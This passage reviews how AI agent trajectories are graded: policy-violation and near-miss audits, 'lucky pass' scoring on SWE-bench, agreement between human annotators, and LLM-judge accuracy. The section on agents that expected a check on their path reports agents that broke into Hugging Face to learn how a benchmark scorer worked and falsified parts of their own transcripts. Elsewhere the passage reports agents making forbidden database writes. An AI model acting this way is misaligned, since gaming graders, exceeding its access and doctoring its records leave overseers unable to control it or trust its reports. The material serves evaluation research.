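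Some violations came from the simulation. In one GPT-5 run, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent refused and found her a new flight instead. She said yes, but the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left in which to book. The judge recorded a promise without an action. Had the agent made the booking, the benchmark would have failed it, because its gold annotation allowed no change to the database. (The run still counts as corrupt for another reason, since the agent had earlier tried to transfer the customer after she refused a transfer.)

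### Skipped checks that did no harm

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues at IBM Research ran a narrower audit in *Near-Miss* (2026). They looked only for faults like the one in the refund example, where the agent changes a record without a required lookup but the result is still correct. They call this a near-miss or latent failure.

In their example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without checking the booking time, so a customer who lied would have got the same result.

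The detector builds on ToolGuard, an earlier tool that turns a policy document into small programs, called guards, for the tools that change records. A guard for cancellations, for example, fetches the reservation and checks its booking date. To audit a finished run, the detector replays the guard for each state-changing call. For each lookup the guard needs, the detector searches the earlier part of the run for that lookup or another that would have returned the same information, and reports a near-miss if it finds neither. An agent is therefore not penalized for getting the booking date by an unusual route.

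Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models on the 50 airline tasks of a corrected version of tau2-bench, four times each. Of the runs with at least one state-changing call, between 8% (Qwen2.5-72b) and 17% (GPT5-chat) ended in the right state after a near-miss. These are shares of runs, although Im cites them as shares of calls. Leaving out the other runs makes sense because, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains, some tau2-bench tasks require the agent to refuse, and a refusal changes nothing in the database.

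The models that openly broke policy most often did not clearly have the most near-misses, so a low rate of visible violations is only weak evidence that hidden ones are rare.

To test the detector, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand. The detector uses code written by a language model to recognise equivalent lookups. With code from Claude Sonnet 4, the detector matched every hand label. With code from GPT-5.1-Codex, it still found every near-miss but raised so many false alarms that one agent's near-miss rate was 17% of all its runs instead of 7%. The main results use the code from Claude Sonnet 4.

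The rate also depends on the test environment. Agents most often skipped looking up a flight's status before changing a booking, and the researchers had added the tool for that lookup because the benchmark lacked it. The detector also accepts a flight search, which gives the same information, so the agents it flagged did skip the check. But a benchmark with fewer required lookups would have produced fewer near-misses.

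### Lucky passes in coding

Coding agents usually have no company policy to check against, so *AgentLens*, by Sahoo and colleagues, compares each passing run with other passing runs on the same task. The audit started with 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Forty-seven tasks had at least five passing runs, enough to build a reference. Those tasks supplied 1,136 passing runs and 679 failing ones.

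A program first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what the agent has already done. Opening a file normally counts as exploration, but it counts as verification if the agent has just edited that file.

The program then merges several passing runs, five in the main evaluation, into one graph. It treats two steps as the same if, for example, they read overlapping lines of the same file or search for similar words. Runs that begin the same way share a path, and the graph branches where they diverge. The reference graph used to score a run never includes that run.

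Sahoo and colleagues compare a run with the graph using four signals, each on a scale from 0 to 100 in the combined score:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | Whether the run visits the reference's steps in roughly the right order | 0.20 |
| Set coverage | The share of the reference's steps that the run visits in any order | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Whether the agent moves forward, with few backtracks and blind retries | 0.30 |
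| Temporal profile | Whether the early, middle and late thirds of the run contain the expected mix of phases | 0.35 |

Coherence is the only one that needs no reference. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

coherence = F / (F + B) × (1 − r / T)

where F is the number of forward moves between phases, such as from exploration to implementation, B is the number of backtracks, r is the number of blind retries and T is the total number of transitions. A run with six forward moves, two backtracks and four blind retries in twelve transitions gets 0.75 × 0.67, or about 0.5.

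The combined score helps distinguish passing runs from failing ones, but a second score, with different weights, determines which passing runs are lucky. It consists of coverage of the closest path in the reference (25 points), coherence (25), the share of the reference's phases that the run matches at least once (18), similarity to the reference's sequence of phases (12), structural alignment (10) and passing the tests (10).

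A passing run is Ideal at 70 points or more, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47. Every passing run gets ten points for passing, so a Lucky run earns fewer than 37 of the other 90.

By this measure, 229 of the 1,136 passing runs were Ideal (20.2%), 785 were Solid (69.1%) and 122 were Lucky (10.7%). The share of passes that were Lucky ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. It could be high even for a model that passed often. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its runs, and 18.7% of those passes were Lucky. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate of the eight models but the third-highest average score on the runs it passed, and it still ranked third when Sahoo and colleagues compared only tasks that all eight models had solved.

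A further set of fixed rules sorts the lucky passes into five kinds.

| Kind | Runs | Typical run |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | A fix within eight steps and no check that it works |
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated attempts and loops until one works |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix that the tests fail to catch |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | A very long, unfocused search |
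| Divergent but valid | 15 | A sound solution unlike the reference |

All five cases of excessive exploration came from GPT-4.1. In one, the agent had made a one-line fix and passed the relevant tests by step 43, then reread the same directories for another 57 steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens. Whether the extra exploration is a fault or merely inefficient depends on the standard for a good trajectory.

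Blind retries alone do not clearly indicate a lucky pass, since they appeared in 39% of lucky runs and 45% of ideal ones. But they lasted longer in lucky runs, wasting an average of 11.4 steps when they occurred, compared with 2.7 in ideal runs.

The method is partly circular. Sahoo and colleagues chose the combined score's weights on 278 separate pilot runs to distinguish passing runs from failing ones as well as possible. On the main set, given one passing and one failing run, the score ranks the passing one higher about 77% of the time. The Lucky cutoff is the combined score's best dividing line between passes and failures, 46.4, rounded up and applied to the second score, although that score has different weights. So a lucky pass is roughly a passing run that looks like a failing one. Such a run may well deserve a closer look, but it did not necessarily follow a bad process.

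The second score especially disadvantages unusual solutions, because 65 of its 100 points measure resemblance to the reference. A perfectly coherent run with nothing in common with the reference would get at most 35 points and count as lucky. In a GPT-5.2-Codex run on the documentation tool Sphinx, the agent found the right file, reproduced the bug with a script, fixed the bug and tested the fix. The run scored 37 because it covered only 11.3% of the reference.

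Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that the lucky rate drops to 9.4% without the 15 divergent-but-valid runs. But a run goes in that category only if it fits none of the other four, so 15 is at best a rough count of the sound solutions that the score penalised.

The rate also depends on which runs serve as references. When the team rebuilt the references from different passing runs, excluding any by the model being scored, the rate was 8.3%. Removing lucky passes from those references raised it to 9.2%.

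The human validation covered only the phase labels, which come from an earlier stage of the method. Five software engineers and two language models labelled the phase of each of 200 steps and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.93). The program's labels matched their consensus 94% of the time. This is good evidence that the phase labels are accurate, but it doesn't show whether an engineer who read the 122 lucky runs would call them badly done.

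### When the tests are at fault

Unlike the faulty refund run, whose result was correct, the 41 incomplete implementations are wrong results that a weak outcome check accepted. A better test would catch them without anyone having to read the trajectories.

One task, fixing a bug in the popular Python library Requests, accounted for 16 of the 122 lucky passes. GPT-5.3-Codex passed after writing a script that reproduced the bug, without editing the library's own code. GPT-4.1 passed after 34 steps of searching, also without an edit. Since neither agent changed the library, either the tests accept the broken version or the records of these runs are incomplete.

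Without the incomplete implementations and the divergent-but-valid runs, 66 lucky passes remain, or 5.8% of all passing runs. If the categories are right, these are the runs whose low scores mainly reflect how the agent worked.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the problem of weak tests directly in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-generated patches and decided whether they would accept each one, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

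Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' approval rates by this figure, so an agent with 34% approval would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug. The result was similar when METR counted a patch as good if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptance.

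METR warns against reading this as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had only one attempt and, unlike human developers, couldn't respond to a reviewer. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

The maintainers saw the patches but not the trajectories. They could have approved a patch that came from forty blind retries, or rejected one that came from a careful run. The rejection rate therefore does not measure how many passing runs took a bad path.

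### Agents that expected a check on their path

The agents in the audits so far showed no evident interest in how the benchmark would grade them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 did show such an interest. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why they broke in.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a security benchmark. Each had to exploit a specific software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the agent got in. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because nobody could exploit the assigned flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for another way to get a passing score, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

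They already had a way to produce correct flags without exploiting the flaw, but they held back because they expected trajectory grading. They had concluded from the paper that describes the benchmark that a model would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who got the flag by the wrong route. METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answer keys.

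As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so outcome grading alone would have passed the improperly obtained flags.

Every method of trajectory grading assumes that the record is accurate, which is only a safe assumption if the agent cannot alter the record. In this case, agents that expected someone to read their trajectories put considerable effort into finding ways to falsify them, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

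METR's conclusion about motive deserves some caution. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, far more text than they could read, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their evidence about motive comes largely from the written reasoning of the agents in the transcripts and the messages those agents sent one another. The transcripts came only from agents that had joined in this communication, so the case cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is among agents in general.

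### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The audits' percentages may be less comparable than they look, so averaging them may not give a sound estimate of how often a passing run followed a bad path.

| Study | What counts as a fault | What decides | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Any of six kinds of violation | GPT-5 as judge | 27–78% | Passing customer-service runs |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | A required lookup that the agent skipped | Generated code | 8–17% | Airline runs with a state-changing call |
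| *AgentLens* (Sahoo and colleagues) | A low score against a reference | Fixed formula | 0.5–23.2% | Passing coding runs |

The audits' rates can't be compared directly, if only because their denominators differ. GPT5-chat had 17 near-misses in its 200 airline runs, or 8.5%. Rabinovich and colleagues divide by the 98 runs with a state-changing call, including some that failed, which gives 17.3%. The other two audits divide by the runs that passed, about 104 in this case, which would give about 16%. For Gemini 3 Pro, dividing by passing runs instead cuts the rate from 14% to about 8%.

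The audits also define faults in overlapping but different ways. An agent that skips a required lookup commits a near-miss and also violates policy compliance as Cao and colleagues define it, so adding the two rates would count some runs twice. An agent that makes every lookup and then misquotes a price violates only policy compliance. Trying forty variations of the same permitted search would count as a fault in the coding audit but not in either of these two.

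Some reported rates do not measure hidden faults. Im found that in 11.1% of tau2-bench runs, agents without safeguards changed the database when they should have refused. Those runs end in the wrong state, so the final-state check fails them. The 11.1% is also an average across domains that differ widely, with 19.3% for airline tasks and 0.8% for retail.

The totals also depend on which models were audited. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed 393 of the 1,136 passing runs in the coding audit but only 3 of the 122 lucky passes. Without those two models, the overall lucky rate would be 16.0% instead of 10.7%. All the audited models are older than the leading models of late 2026, whose rates could be higher or lower.

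Comparisons within one audit are more reliable, because the same checker graded every model on the same tasks. The gap between Kimi and Mistral in the tau-bench audit is a good example, since both models' runs were judged by GPT-5, which had not produced any of them.

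## How far human experts agree when they grade trajectories

The audits of passing runs relied on human readers at several points. Cao and colleagues, for example, reviewed their judge's flags by hand. We can trust such a review only if another careful reader would reach the same verdicts. Two studies from late 2026, one on computer tasks and one on customer service, measured how often readers agree and found very different results.

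### Step labels on computer tasks

OSWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate a Linux desktop by reading screenshots, clicking and typing, and a program checks the files they produce. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) had people grade the intermediate steps. They divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each depending on the one before. A task might be to open a presentation, add a slide, give it a title and save the file under a new name.

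Annotators reviewed a recorded run of each task, with an average length of 55 steps, and answered four questions about every step: which subgoal the agent was working on, whether the agent could achieve that subgoal in the environment, whether the step visibly advanced it, and whether the step completed it. This produced 67,264 labels for about 16,800 steps.

The 25 annotators and reviewers came from five countries. Annotators needed a degree and at least six months' experience labelling such runs, and had to pass tests in English, Linux and the labelling procedure. They were not allowed to use language models. A reviewer labelled each run independently before seeing the annotator's work, and returned that work if the two disagreed on more than 5% of steps.

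| Question about a step | Kappa between annotator and reviewer |
|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 |
| Feasibility | 0.847 |
| Progress | 0.869 |
| Completion | 0.940 |

These values are very high, partly because of the study's design. Checkers dropped any task whose goal scored below five out of five for clarity. The guidelines allow a step to target only the previous step's subgoal or the subgoal after it, so the annotator mainly has to notice when the agent moves on. They also settle recurring doubts in advance. For example, checking a finished subgoal again does not count as progress. If the comparison used the annotators' labels after rework, the kappas also overstate how well two people agree at first.

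Agreement was lowest on feasibility and progress, which Wang and colleagues suspect are more subjective. A menu option can seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether a step that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug counts as progress.

To rank current agents, the team replaced the human graders with a language-model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which matched the human labels well on completion but much less well on feasibility and progress. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better, at 77.7%. Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld, but the new tasks are longer and involve more applications, so the gap can't be attributed to grading by subgoal alone.

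The step labels also show wasted effort that completion scores don't measure. Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but spent more than 50 steps on irrelevant actions, and in one such run it was stuck for 59 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 completed about as many tasks (76.4%) but took 109 steps per task, compared with 76 for Opus 5. It also spent an average of 40 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, while Opus 5 spent fewer than 10. Only 39% of clicks by the open-weight model Minimax M3 advanced a subgoal, often because it missed the button, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. The judge labels progress and feasibility less reliably, so the exact figures are uncertain, but differences this large are probably real.

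### Three questions about 120 customer-service runs

Im asked broader questions. The two annotators whose policy labels served earlier to illustrate kappa in fact answered three yes-or-no questions about each of the 120 runs, which came from the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench:

- Task correctness: did the agent handle a legitimate request correctly, or properly refuse an illegitimate one?
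- Policy compliance: did the agent keep to the company's policy?
- Decision to change data: did the agent change the database when it should have, and leave it alone when it should not?

Both annotators had the policy, the whole conversation and the tool calls that changed data. Neither saw the gold annotation, the name of the agent's model or any automatic verdict.

| Question | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
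|---|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | 84.2% | 50% | 0.686 |
| Decision to change data | 75.0% | 52% | 0.477 |
| Policy compliance, before the meeting | 65.0% | 49% | 0.317 |
| Policy compliance, after the meeting | 74.2% | 63% | 0.306 |

The chance column comes from solving the formula for kappa for pₑ:

pₑ = (pₐ − κ) / (1 − κ)

For policy compliance after the meeting, the agreement expected by chance is (0.742 − 0.306) / (1 − 0.306), or about 0.628. Kappa is low because the annotators' actual agreement was only 11 percentage points higher, out of a possible 37.

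Together with Gwet's AC1, these figures are enough to reconstruct how the two people's labels fell.

| | Annotator B: compliant | Annotator B: violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: compliant | 76 | 7 | 83 |
| Annotator A: violation | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 120 |

Chance agreement, calculated from the totals, is (83/120 × 100/120) + (37/120 × 20/120) = 0.628. The table also shows why AC1, at 0.595, is so much higher than kappa. The annotators agreed on 89 runs, but both considered 76 of those compliant. They agreed on only 13 of the 44 runs in which at least one of them saw a violation, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to test whether a judge can find violations.

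Lopsided labels explain much of the difference between policy compliance and the decision to change data, where raw agreement was almost the same (90 runs instead of 89). With chance agreement of 52%, the policy kappa would have been about 0.46. *SpecEval* (2025), in which crowdworkers checked chatbot replies against developers' written rules, attributes its low kappas to the same effect, because most replies were compliant. But lopsided labels cannot fully explain Im's result, because before the meeting chance agreement was only 49% and kappa was still 0.317.

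At the meeting, the annotators also agreed to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, so an agent that corrected its own mistake would still count as compliant. This is sensible for many purposes, but it makes the label depend more on the outcome and less on the trajectory. The faulty refund run, which skipped the eligibility check but paid the right amount, could well pass under this rule.

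### Why some questions divide graders

These two studies are hard to compare directly because their samples and annotator training differed. Im's sample was chosen to cover different patterns of disagreement between automatic evaluators, so it probably contains more difficult cases than a random sample would. Wang and colleagues removed unclear tasks before labelling began. Im's annotators had only one practice run.

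Better evidence comes from studies in which the same people answered different questions about the same runs. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had outside annotators grade 106 web-browsing runs, with at least two people per run. Kappa was between 0.53 and 0.57 on whether the agent achieved the user's goal, and between 0.36 and 0.45 on how well it had worked, allowing for obstacles outside its control. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two researchers looked for several kinds of fault in 185 runs by agents that operate graphical interfaces. Kappa was 0.792 for loops, which are easy to see in a record, and 0.472 for the catch-all category "other".

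The refund example contains both kinds of question. Almost any two readers would agree on whether the agent called the eligibility check before paying, because the trajectory records it. But if the order page had already stated that the item was returnable, readers could disagree on whether the agent had sufficient grounds to pay, because that depends on how they read the shop's procedure.

Annotators can also disagree about what the user intended. Rosset and colleagues consider an agent that books a table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy, a rival booking site. They decided that the user mainly wants the table and would normally accept this, but another team could reasonably fail the run. Their process guidelines also penalise an agent for giving up after one failed attempt, so annotators must decide how many attempts would have been enough.

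Experts tend to agree well on whether an agent completed its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery on computer tasks, kappa for full task completion ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) report 0.782 among three experts who graded 100 runs by agents that work from images.

Graders can disagree even on a question that sounds factual if it asks about causes. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked computer-science students to find the step that introduced the decisive error in a failed run. Pairs of annotators chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Runs averaged 156 steps, so 40% is far better than guessing, but it is too low to treat one person's answer as the truth. Annotators can disagree because they have to decide which of several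 errors mattered and whether the agent later repaired it. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had to tie every faulty step to explicit evidence, such as a violated constraint, and still reached only 0.538 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two graders.

In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built customer-service tasks around passages in Amazon's return policy that have no single correct reading, such as what counts as "unused". Expert annotators who scored the conversations on five-point scales gave the same score 23% of the time and came within one point of each other 72% of the time. Borkakoty and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that the experts agreed on the direction of a judgement. That seems generous, because two people choosing each score with equal probability would match 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time.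 Most of the study's kappas, which penalise near misses only lightly, were also at or below chance.

### Cost, fatigue and shortcuts

Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and the project took more than 5,000 person-hours. That is an average of over 16 hours per task, or almost 18 minutes for every step of every run. As a rough illustration, 5,000 hours would cost about $72,000 at the $14.33 an hour that *SpecEval* paid its crowdworkers. Wang and colleagues estimate that their best judge can label the same runs for $250.

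Shorter runs take less time to grade, but grading many of them still takes many hours. Annotation for *Counsel* took about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 per data-science coding run, even though the annotators were reviewing errors already flagged by a judge. At 20 minutes per run, two people would need a combined 80 hours for Im's 120 runs and 1,440 hours for the full set of 2,160.

Grading long runs by hand is also "exhausting and error-prone", according to Podivilov and colleagues, who doubt that human labels deserve to be the gold standard. Their coding benchmark, *AgentLens* (July 2026), is unrelated to the audit of the same name by Sahoo and colleagues. In trials that Podivilov's team acknowledges were small and informal, a language-model judge seemed to agree with people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. Wang and colleagues found that reviewers who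 only commented on an annotator's work could point out particular mistakes but struggled to cover a whole run, so the team had them label the run themselves first.

The usual ways of saving time make the labels harder to trust, and nobody can measure agreement on runs that only one person labelled. For *Counsel*, three people labelled the first 15 runs, and one person labelled each of the rest. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, had a model mark suspicious passages first and a single annotator check them, because failed runs averaged 65,100 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

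Using two annotators is not much better than using one if both start from the same draft labels. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for labels on failed coding runs, but both annotators were reviewing labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that agreement may come from accepting the same suggestions, including wrong ones.

Im, the study's author, was one of the two annotators, and the other was a product manager at the same company who had no part in designing the study. Hiding the automatic verdicts kept them from favouring a particular evaluator on individual runs, but it could not remove the assumptions that colleagues share about good service. Shared assumptions would normally raise agreement, so two strangers might have agreed even less on policy compliance.

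### Human labels as a standard for judges

Testing a judge requires one label per run, so research teams have to resolve disagreements. Im's annotators met to settle 80 of their 360 labels, spread over 62 runs, and wrote down a reason for each decision. They also added a rule that the agent's decision counts as wrong if the customer confirms a request and then ends the conversation before the agent can make the change. The rule affected seven runs. One of Cao and colleagues' GPT-5 runs ended this way, and a reader could fairly blame the simulated customer instead. Settling disagreements like this makes the labels consistent, but partly by adopting conventions.

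Im repeated the comparison of evaluators without the settled labels to test how much those labels mattered. The main results for task correctness and changes to data held, but the order of the evaluators on policy compliance changed, so Im does not rank them on it.

Human graders also miss faults that an automatic grader finds. After Rosset and colleagues showed their annotators an automatic grader's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Most had apparently overlooked a fault, though some may have deferred to a confident explanation. The team also rechecked 30 runs that experts had labelled successful for AgentRewardBench, an earlier set of web-browsing runs, and disagreed with 8 of the labels. Since the team applied its own guidelines, some of these disagreements may reflect a different standard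 rather than a mistake by the experts.

Disagreement between annotators also limits how good a judge can look. Suppose every run in Im's policy question has a correct answer, and each annotator independently gets a fraction e of them wrong. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.742

This gives an e of about 0.15, so a perfect judge would appear wrong on about 15% of runs when scored against either annotator alone. Adjudicated labels should contain fewer errors, but we can't calculate how many from the agreement figures.

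When independent annotators nearly always agree, as they do on whether a step completed a subgoal, a judge that contradicts their labels is probably wrong. On policy compliance, a judge that contradicts them may only have interpreted the policy differently. Matching the agreement between humans is also much less impressive at a kappa of 0.3 than at 0.9, because a judge could reach 0.3 and still miss most of the violations that either annotator saw.

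## How closely language-model judges match human graders

Language-model judges agree with human graders much more closely in some studies than in others. Judges match experts about as well as experts match one another in the most favourable studies, but in the least favourable one, a judge passed more than nine in ten of the runs that people had failed.

### Judges with a detailed rubric

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, test agents on 320 tasks from fields such as finance, law and travel. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gives each turn of a run four scores between 0 and 1, for goal alignment (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and verification of results (v). They combine as

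turn score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

In one run, an agent had to find a university paper and use it to work out the volume of a fish bag. In one turn, it opened an irrelevant page. The judge gave that turn 0.3 for goal alignment and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for the other three criteria, which combined to 0.22. The turn therefore scored 0.3 × 0.22, or 0.066, even though the agent later got the right answer.

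The judge works from detailed guidance based on the correct answer. Each task has its own rubric with about 39 items. For example, the rubric for a task to reconcile three files of sales records lists the columns the agent should match, and it gives higher efficiency marks for reading all three files in one call than for reading them one by one. Experts wrote the rubrics for 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the others from each task and its reference solution, and people reviewed them.

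Three experts checked the language-model judge by scoring 50 turns with the same rubrics, which gave 200 pairs of scores. Cohen's kappa was 0.851 between the judge and the experts' average, close to the 0.874 among the experts. When the judge and the experts differed, they were within one level of the scale 87% of the time. Agreement was lowest on verification, at 0.829, probably because people can reasonably differ on how much checking is enough.

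*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports even closer agreement. The agents it tests investigate a copy of a hacked server's disk, then write reports on the attack and a plan for repairing the damage. Security experts prepared 280 checkpoints, each describing something the agent should have found or fixed. Three judges from different developers score the reports against these checkpoints, and the benchmark averages their scores.

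A security expert graded a sample of 60 checkpoints, with ten runs for each, without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores and the judges' had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and differed by an average of 0.15 points on scales that go up to 2 or 3. Averaging probably improved the agreement, because any two of the judges gave the same score only 72% to 75% of the time. With only one expert, the study doesn't show how well two people would have agreed.

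The judges in *SecRespond* read the agent's finished reports but not its steps, so the 0.96 figure is evidence about grading results against a checklist and provides little evidence about grading trajectories.

### Step labels on computer tasks

For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia asked language-model judges the same questions about every step that human annotators had answered. The judges received a list of subgoals but no description of what a good step looks like. They had to read a whole run at once, which could include hundreds of screenshots, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large.

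The measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. In the table, Sol is the largest GPT-5.6 model and Luna is the smallest. The human column compares two people who worked independently.

| Question about a step | Human | Sol, most reasoning | Sol, no reasoning | Luna, most reasoning |
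|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| Feasibility | 91.6 | 61.9 | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 52.8 |
| Completion | 97.6 | 94.3 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| Average | 95.4 | 82.0 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| Cost for all 305 tasks | – | $250 | $189 | $15 |

The best judge comes close to human performance on completion but is far behind on feasibility and progress. Human annotators marked 15.3% of steps as aimed at an impossible subgoal, so a judge that called every step feasible would be right about 85% of the time and have a macro-F1 of roughly 46. The best judge's feasibility score of 61.9 is not a large improvement on that.

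More reasoning greatly improved Sol's labels for completion but worsened its labels for feasibility. Sol labeled 9.7% of steps infeasible without reasoning, but only 5.1% with the most reasoning. Even if all those labels in the second case were correct, Sol would have found only about a third of the infeasible steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning leads the model to overestimate what is possible.

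Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. With the most reasoning, Luna averaged 75.7. The middle-sized Terra averaged 80.9 at ten times Luna's cost, and Sol averaged 82.0 at 1.6 times Terra's cost. Extra reasoning on a smaller model was often better value than using a larger one. For example, Terra with the most reasoning slightly outperformed Sol with a medium amount and cost 22% less.

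Some errors on individual steps don't matter for a whole run. On average, the judge's estimate of the share of subgoals completed in a task was off by 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for a human. That is accurate enough to rank agents roughly by completion, but not to decide whether an agent should have recognised an impossible subgoal and stopped.

### Pass or fail without a rubric

Im tested the kind of judge a working support desk might use. Im ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on each of 2,160 airline and retail conversations from tau2-bench, and it returned pass or fail each time. Im gave the judge the simulated customer's goal but not the company's policy or the gold annotation.

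The two verdicts on the same run matched 98.2% of the time. However, the judge agreed with state-based scoring, the benchmark's own check against the gold annotation, on only 56.2% of runs. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a run that state-based scoring had failed. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that state-based scoring failed, and it failed only 17 runs that state-based scoring passed.

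Because a gold annotation can be wrong, Im also compared both methods with the labels two people had given to 120 runs, weighting the runs to represent the full set. State-based scoring agreed with the human labels on whether the agent handled the task correctly in 81.8% of runs, and the judge agreed in 58.4%. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%.

By these estimates, people would have failed about 43% of the runs, and the judge would have passed roughly 92% of those. Passing every run would have matched the human labels 56.8% of the time, less than two percentage points below the judge's rate.

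### A rule that compares two facts

In one of Im's runs, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow it, but the agent cancels anyway. The conversation ends politely, and the judge passes it. Im calls this a premature commitment, or a forbidden write, because the agent changed the database when it should have refused.

The 120 labelled runs contained 11 forbidden writes, and the judge passed all 11. A simple rule caught every one. It uses the gold annotation only to determine whether the task calls for any change to the database, and it fails the run if that doesn't match whether a change took place.

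The rule scored perfectly on forbidden writes because it uses the same gold annotation that Im used to define them. Im counted a run as a forbidden write if people considered the agent's decision wrong and the agent made a change that the annotation did not expect. A fairer test is the full set of 53 runs in which people disagreed with the agent's decision about changing data. The rule caught 24 of these and missed 29, including 25 in which a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The rule also wrongly failed 6 of the 67 runs in which the decision was right.

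The rule agreed with the human labels on task correctness 76.6% of the time, significantly more often than the judge did. That is a poor result for the judge, since the rule doesn't use any information about what the agent said or changed.

The rule would pass the faulty refund run, because a refund was due and the agent paid one. It also depends on someone supplying the one bit. Im suggests that a company could specify in advance which types of request should lead to a change. That would work for requests the policy always forbids, but only some customers who ask for a refund are entitled to one.

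### More information and a stronger judge

To test whether the judge gave false passes because it didn't know the policy, Im added the full policy document to the prompt and judged all 2,160 runs again. On the labelled runs, the judge's agreement with people on task correctness rose from 58.4% to 62.2%, but it still passed all 11 forbidden writes.

Another possible cause was the limit on the judge's input length, which had cut the middle out of 57 of the 120 labelled transcripts. Giving the judge the full text changed no agreement figure by more than two percentage points. Im then tried larger models, again with full transcripts.

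| Evaluator | Agreement on task correctness | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions to change data caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 51 | 40 |
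| One-bit rule | 76.6% | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| State-based scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 40 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the older models, and it made about as many false passes as false fails. It still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Its agreement with people did not differ significantly from the one-bit rule's, but the uncertainty is too large to show that the two are equally good.

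When given the policy, Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 runs that people considered correct in every respect. Im concludes that the policy made Sol stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. The numbers fit that conclusion, but some of the 40 runs may contain real faults. Im's annotators judged compliance by the final state, so a judge that penalised a skipped lookup would contradict their label even if it had read the policy correctly.

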